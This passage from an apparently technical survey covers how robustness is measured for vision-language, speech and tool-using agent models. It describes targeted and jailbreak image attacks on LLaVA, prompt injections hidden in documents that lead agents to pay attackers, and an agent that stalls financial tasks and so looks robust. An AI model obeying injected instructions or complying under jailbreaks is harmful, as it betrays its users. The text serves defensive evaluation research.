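A limit on changes to the input also does not protect the training data. *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning* (2026) considers an attacker who alters training labels. It computes a separate certificate for each target label, based on how many training labels the attacker would have to flip to change a prediction to that label.

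## Models that describe images, transcribe speech or carry out tasks

A verifier can rule out wrong labels one by one only if the model chooses from a fixed list. Many current models instead write sentences or act on a user's behalf. These models can also be partially robust, because an attacker can fail to get the sentence or action they want and still ruin the result. However, evaluators need other ways to count the attacker's successes and the model's errors.

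### Scoring free text

A vision-language model takes an image and a question or instruction and writes a reply one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, there are about 10^45 possible ten-token replies. When K, the number of possible replies, is that large, the upper limit on the error rate, K − 1 times the target hit rate, is useless. Evaluators also can't draw targets uniformly, because nearly every random string of tokens is gibberish. Instead, they write a few target sentences by hand or use the description of another image.

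Researchers then have to decide what counts as a successful targeted attack. The strictest rule requires the exact target sentence to appear in the reply, which misses paraphrases that would suit the attacker just as well. Under a looser rule, a second language model judges whether the reply means the same as the target, but it can make mistakes.

Errors are harder to define here than in classification, since an image has many correct descriptions. Evaluators usually replace accuracy with a task score. For captions, they commonly use CIDEr, which measures how closely a caption matches several human-written ones and gives more weight to distinctive phrases. CIDEr scores can exceed 100. For questions about images, an answer gets full marks if at least three of ten human annotators gave it.

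The untargeted attacker looks for an allowed image x' that maximises

−Σ over t of log P(y_t | y_1, …, y_(t−1), x', question)

where y_1, y_2 and so on are the tokens of a correct reply. The targeted attacker minimises the same sum for the chosen sentence. The untargeted version has a weakness, because making "sofa" unlikely may only lead the model to answer "couch". *Textual Response-Aware Guidance for Zero-Shot Adversarial Robustness of Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes a test that attacks up to five reference replies per example and keeps the lowest score, including the score on the clean image.

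An average score also doesn't show how many replies are wrong. If the average CIDEr score falls from 100 to 50, every caption may have become somewhat worse, or half of them may have become useless. To distinguish these cases, the evaluator has to choose a score below which a reply counts as a failure and report the share of replies below it.

### Robust encoders in 2024

LLaVA-1.5, an open vision-language model, uses CLIP's image encoder to turn a picture into a list of numbers, called an embedding, which it passes to a language model. Schlarmann, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Robust CLIP*, replaced the encoder with a more robust one and left the rest of LLaVA unchanged. Their method, FARE, trains a new encoder φ to minimise

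max over x' within ε of ‖φ(x') − φ₀(x)‖²

where φ₀ is the original encoder. The embedding of an attacked image then stays close to the original embedding of the clean one. The training needs no labels, and it doesn't depend on what the attacker wants the model to write.

The targeted test used 10,000 steps of Auto-PGD to try to make LLaVA output each of six sentences, such as advice to sell one's stocks, on 25 images. With the original encoder, LLaVA produced the exact sentence in all 150 attacks, even at 2/255. With an encoder trained by FARE at 4/255, it never did at 2/255 or 4/255. If the 150 attacks were independent, the true hit rate could still be about 2%. The same attack was much less successful with 500 steps.

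The defence did much worse against untargeted attacks at 4/255. On COCO, a set of everyday photographs, LLaVA's CIDEr score with the FARE encoder fell from 102.4 to 40.9. On VQAv2, a set of questions about images, accuracy fell from 68.3% to 30.5%. With the original encoder, the scores fell from 115.5 to 3.1 and from 74.5% to zero, so FARE did protect against both kinds of attack. But untargeted attacks still removed more than half of the model's score, even though targeted attacks never produced the chosen sentence. The researchers stopped attacking an image once its score fell below a threshold, so a longer attack might have lowered the averages further.

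In some of their examples, targeted attacks failed but still caused errors. With an encoder from an earlier method, TeCoA, LLaVA described a clean photograph as a yellow train at a station. After an attack meant to produce the stock-market sentence, it described the same photograph as a yellow bus at a gas station. In another example, its description changed from a black horse in the snow to a black dog.

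Schlarmann and colleagues also tested jailbreaks, in which an altered image is meant to make the model comply with harmful requests. Any compliant reply counts as a success, so the attacker's goal is broader than forcing one exact sentence but narrower than causing any error. With the original encoder, LLaVA complied with 12 of 40 requests without an attack, 24 with perturbations of up to 16/255, and 36 with perturbations of up to 64/255. With FARE, it complied with 13, 15 and 23. They call this test preliminary and warn that it may overestimate robustness.

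### Encoders and attacks in 2026

Newer methods now use FARE as a baseline, and some improve on it only slightly. At 4/255, the method in *Dual Adversarial Fine-tuning for Enhancing Robustness of Large Vision Language Model* (2026) raised LLaVA's average caption score by 2.1 and its average accuracy on questions by 0.9 points compared with FARE.

Malik, Naseer and Khan (2026), in *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models*, obtained larger gains with an encoder adversarially trained on a huge set of captioned images from the web. They trained LLaVA to work with this encoder, so the encoder's embeddings did not have to stay close to CLIP's. In a second version, they also attacked the images while training LLaVA to follow instructions. The table shows averages over two captioning datasets and four question sets, under an untargeted attack at 8/255 that uses several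 reference replies.

| Image encoder | Captions, clean | Captions, attacked | Answers, clean | Answers, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 100.3 | 1.1 | 54.6% | 0% |
| FARE | 87.6 | 13.0 | 48.5% | 14.2% |
| Web-scale training | 96.1 | 41.6 | 51.9% | 25.9% |
| The same, with attacks during instruction training | 92.1 | 43.5 | 49.4% | 30.2% |

Malik and colleagues also ran a 10,000-step targeted attack, with three target captions for each of 25 images. The attack nearly always produced the chosen caption with the original encoder, and mostly succeeded against FARE at 8/255. Both new versions suppressed the attack at that budget and still described the images well under attack. However, an untargeted attack at the same budget cut the better version's caption score from 92.1 to 43.5. This is the clearest recent case of partial robustness in a vision-language model, although 75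 targeted attacks are too few to measure a low success rate precisely.

A weaker untargeted attack, which used only one reference reply per image, left FARE's average caption score at 39.0, three times the score under the stronger attack.

*Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses*, a July 2026 paper, has the same problem. It defines targeted and untargeted success rates for classifiers and for models that answer questions about images, but for LLaVA it reports only untargeted attacks. These were tested on 500 VQAv2 questions that every version of the model had answered correctly. A 100-step PGD attack at 4/255 caused errors on 35.0% of the questions when LLaVA used the original encoder and 13.8% when it used FARE. At 16/255, the figures were 39.6% and 34.6%.

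These success rates are almost certainly too low. Schlarmann and colleagues had reduced the original model's accuracy on the same dataset to zero at 4/255, using several reference answers and some targeted runs. Quadrupling the budget raised the success rate against the original encoder by less than five points, which suggests that the search was failing. PGD used only one reference answer, so the model may often have switched to another acceptable answer.

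The paper does give both targeted and untargeted success rates for image-cleaning defences such as DiffPure. In the transfer benchmark described earlier, only 2.9% of targeted attacks succeeded against DiffPure. When the attack was built using a similar defence, it produced the chosen label on DiffPure 66.0% of the time at a perturbation limit of 16/255, and an untargeted version always caused an error. DiffPure's apparent resistance to chosen labels was therefore largely due to the weakness of the earlier attack.

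### Undefended models that seem to resist

A weak search can also make an ordinary vision-language model look partially robust. Zini, Addad and Kapusta (2026) attacked four open models with no added defence in *Breaking the weakest link to evade vision language models*. To save computation, they used only the image encoder. The targeted attack moved each image's embedding towards that of a second, randomly chosen ImageNet photograph, and the untargeted attack moved it as far as possible from its starting point. A small language model judged whether the description matched the target image's content, for the targeted attack, or differed from the original description, for the untargeted one. The table shows the results for 1,000 images at a budget of about 13/255.

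| Model | Description matches the target | Description differs from the original |
|---|---|---|
| Granite-Vision-3.2-2B | 41.2% | 99.8% |
| FastVLM-7B | 26.4% | 99.8% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 9.2% | 93.7% |
| Phi-3.5-Vision | 2.0% | 93.0% |

Zini and colleagues call Phi-3.5-Vision "highly robust" to targeted attacks. Their results make this doubtful, since the attack's hit rate did not rise when they quadrupled the perturbation budget to about 51/255. The attack also ran for only 50 steps, far fewer than the 10,000 that Schlarmann and colleagues used to force exact sentences.

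The 2.0% may not include any attacks that worked. About 13% of ImageNet's labels are dogs or their relatives, so both photographs show one in roughly 1.7% of random pairs. A judge might accept "a dog on the grass" as a match for "a dog on a sofa" even if the attack had no effect. The untargeted rates have a similar problem, because the researchers did not report how often the judge found a difference between two descriptions of an unaltered image. But those rates are above 93%, and such mistakes could explain most of that only if the judge was very poor.

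### Moving an embedding towards a target

Many attacks on CLIP-like encoders push an image's embedding towards that of a target phrase, with the similarity between the two taken as evidence of success. Yang and Zhou (2026), in *Does Target Alignment Mean Target Recovery?*, tested whether another network can recognise the target in such an image. They distinguish five levels of evidence: the attacker's intended target, similarity inside the attacked encoder, recognition by an independent model, an effect on a later task such as captioning, and recognition by people. Their experiments cover similarity inside the encoder and recognition by an independent model.

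The attack both promotes the target and suppresses the true label. It minimises

−0.4 · cos(image, target text) + λ · cos(image, true text)

where cos is the similarity of two embeddings. The weight λ is 0.5 while the encoder still assigns the true label and 0.1 afterwards. The judge is a ResNet-50 trained separately on ImageNet. For each altered image, Yang and Zhou calculate how far the target's logit has risen relative to the judge's other logits, then subtract the average rise for 16 other labels chosen at random. If the target rises by 3 and the other labels by an average of 1, the image scores 2. The subtraction removes changes that would have helped any label.

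To give the scores a scale, they blended ordinary photographs with real photographs of the target class at 25%, 50%, 75% and 100%. The judge's score rose with each step. Before running the main experiments, they set the score for a half-and-half blend, 5.37, as the reference level. The table gives the averages for six encoders at 64/255, each based on 300 attacks. The last column is the share of images for which the target was among the judge's five most likely labels.

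| Encoder | Similarity to target | Judge's score | Target in judge's top five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 0.49 | 0.66 | 2.0% |
| SigLIP | 0.28 | 0.35 | 1.3% |
| FARE | 0.38 | 3.29 | 18.0% |
| TRADES | 0.32 | 4.30 | 21.3% |
| PMG | 0.32 | 4.90 | 26.3% |
| TeCoA | 0.32 | 4.98 | 26.7% |

The last four encoders had adversarial training. Images attacked on the original CLIP encoder have the highest similarity to the target, yet the judge detects almost nothing of the target in them. The target is much more recognisable in images attacked on the robust encoders, which fits the earlier finding that slightly robust source networks produce better targeted transfer attacks. Within each robust encoder, images with a larger gain in similarity tended to score higher with the judge, with correlations of 0.24 to 0.51, while the correlation for the original CLIP encoder was about zero. Similarity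 therefore gives some indication of how recognisable the target is among images attacked on the same robust encoder, but it can't be used to compare encoders.

No encoder reached the reference level on average. However, when Yang and Zhou repeated the half-and-half blend on other images, it scored 4.65, below PMG and TeCoA. They do not settle whether the attacks on those two encoders match the blend. At 4/255, all six encoders scored below 0.4.

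An attack can succeed on its victim despite a low score from the judge, because the attacker only needs the victim to produce the target, whether or not another network could find it in the image. At the same 4/255, LLaVA with an undefended CLIP encoder wrote the attacker's exact sentence every time, although that test used a larger encoder and a different attack. To find out whether a vision-language model resists a chosen description, evaluators have to read its replies, since neither similarity nor an independent judge measures them.

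### Transcripts and the word error rate

Speech recognition has a standard measure of how wrong a transcript is. The word error rate counts the substitutions S, deletions D and insertions I needed to turn the correct transcript, of N words, into the system's output:

word error rate = (S + D + I) / N

In an invented example, a speaker says "meet me at the north gate at nine", and an attacker alters the recording so that the system will transcribe it as "cancel the meeting". If the system instead writes "beat knee hat the norse gait hat mine", the attack has failed to produce the attacker's phrase, but seven of the eight words are wrong, a word error rate of 87.5%. The rate can exceed 100% if the system inserts many words.

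Suppose a defence adds noise to every recording to disrupt the attacker's finely tuned change. It might cut the rate of exact target transcripts from 95% to zero while the word error rate under an untargeted attack stays at 60%. The defence would then stop an attacker from dictating commands, but users would still get transcripts full of errors. The evaluator should also measure the word error rate on clean recordings, because the noise may itself cause some of the errors.

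Word error rate counts all words equally. Writing "five" for "nine" in the example gives a rate of only 12.5%, but sends the listener to the gate at the wrong time. Requiring an exact match with the attacker's target is also crude, since a transcript that differs by one word may serve the attacker equally well. An evaluator can measure how close the attack came by calculating a second word error rate against the target transcript, where zero means complete success for the attacker.

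### Agents that read hostile documents

An agent is a language model that uses tools, for example to send email or make payments. In a prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in a document, web page or message that the agent reads while working for a user. AgentDojo, a widely used benchmark, tests agents against these attacks in simulated banking, office, travel and Slack environments. One check tests whether the agent carried out the attacker's goal, and another tests whether it completed the user's task.

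An agent can complete the user's task, the attacker's task, both or neither, so the two need separate checks, whereas a classifier's three outcomes never overlap. The closest equivalent of an "other error" is an episode in which the agent ignores the attacker's goal and fails the user's task.

In *CT0* (2026), an agent without a guard carried out the attacker's goal in 16 of 64 attacked episodes and completed the user's task in 42. A guard that blocks text matching fixed patterns stopped all the attacks from succeeding, but the agent then completed only 18 of the 64 user tasks. It therefore did neither task in 46 episodes. Without the guard, it did neither in between 6 and 22, depending on how often it did both. A better guard, also tested in the paper, let through two of the 64 attacks. When there was no attack, the agent completed 22 of 32 tasks with this guard and 23 without one.

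Evaluators need to measure task success both with and without an attack to find out whether the attack or the defence is causing the failures. In tests with DeepSeek-v4-Pro, *AutoDojo* (2026) found that a filter called PIGuard reduced the success rate of a fixed attack from under 10% to zero, but also cut the share of tasks completed without an attack from 89.5% to 54.4%. Attacks adapted to the defence still succeeded 8.2% of the time. On banking tasks with an undefended Gemini 2.5 Flash, the success rate of the adapted attacks ranged from 13.9% to 66.7% depending on the user's instructions, and was highest when the user left the most decisions to the agent.

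An agent can also get a perfect robustness score by doing nothing. In *Render Before Reading* (2026), Claude Haiku 4.5 never carried out the attacker's goal under the default instructions, but the researchers found in the records that it often put off financial actions when details were missing. They therefore told it that it had enough information to act. They also counted successful attacks in two ways. The strict count includes only cases where the agent completes the attacker's goal with the right details. The relaxed count also includes attempts with wrong or missing details, such as trying to pay the attacker but getting the account number wrong.

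Some defences train the model itself. Peng, Lian and colleagues (2026), in *SecOPD*, have the model answer a request that contains an injection, and then score each token z_t of the reply by

log P₀(z_t | clean input) − log P(z_t | attacked input)

Both probabilities also depend on the tokens already written. P₀ comes from the original model, which is given the same request without the injection, and P comes from the model in training. Training makes tokens with a positive score more likely. If a reply mixes the user's task with the attacker's, training can reinforce the part that does the user's task and discourage the rest. The method therefore teaches the model both to ignore the attacker and to finish the user's task.

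On AgentDojo, the trained model made the attacker's tool call in 4.7% of cases, compared with 5.5% for an earlier defence, Meta-SecAlign. The difference was far larger on another benchmark, where a second model learned to attack each defence and had ten tries per example. It succeeded on 9.0% of examples against the new defence and 94.0% against Meta-SecAlign. The AgentDojo attack was fixed, so those results are weak evidence of how either defence would perform on that benchmark against an attacker who adapts.
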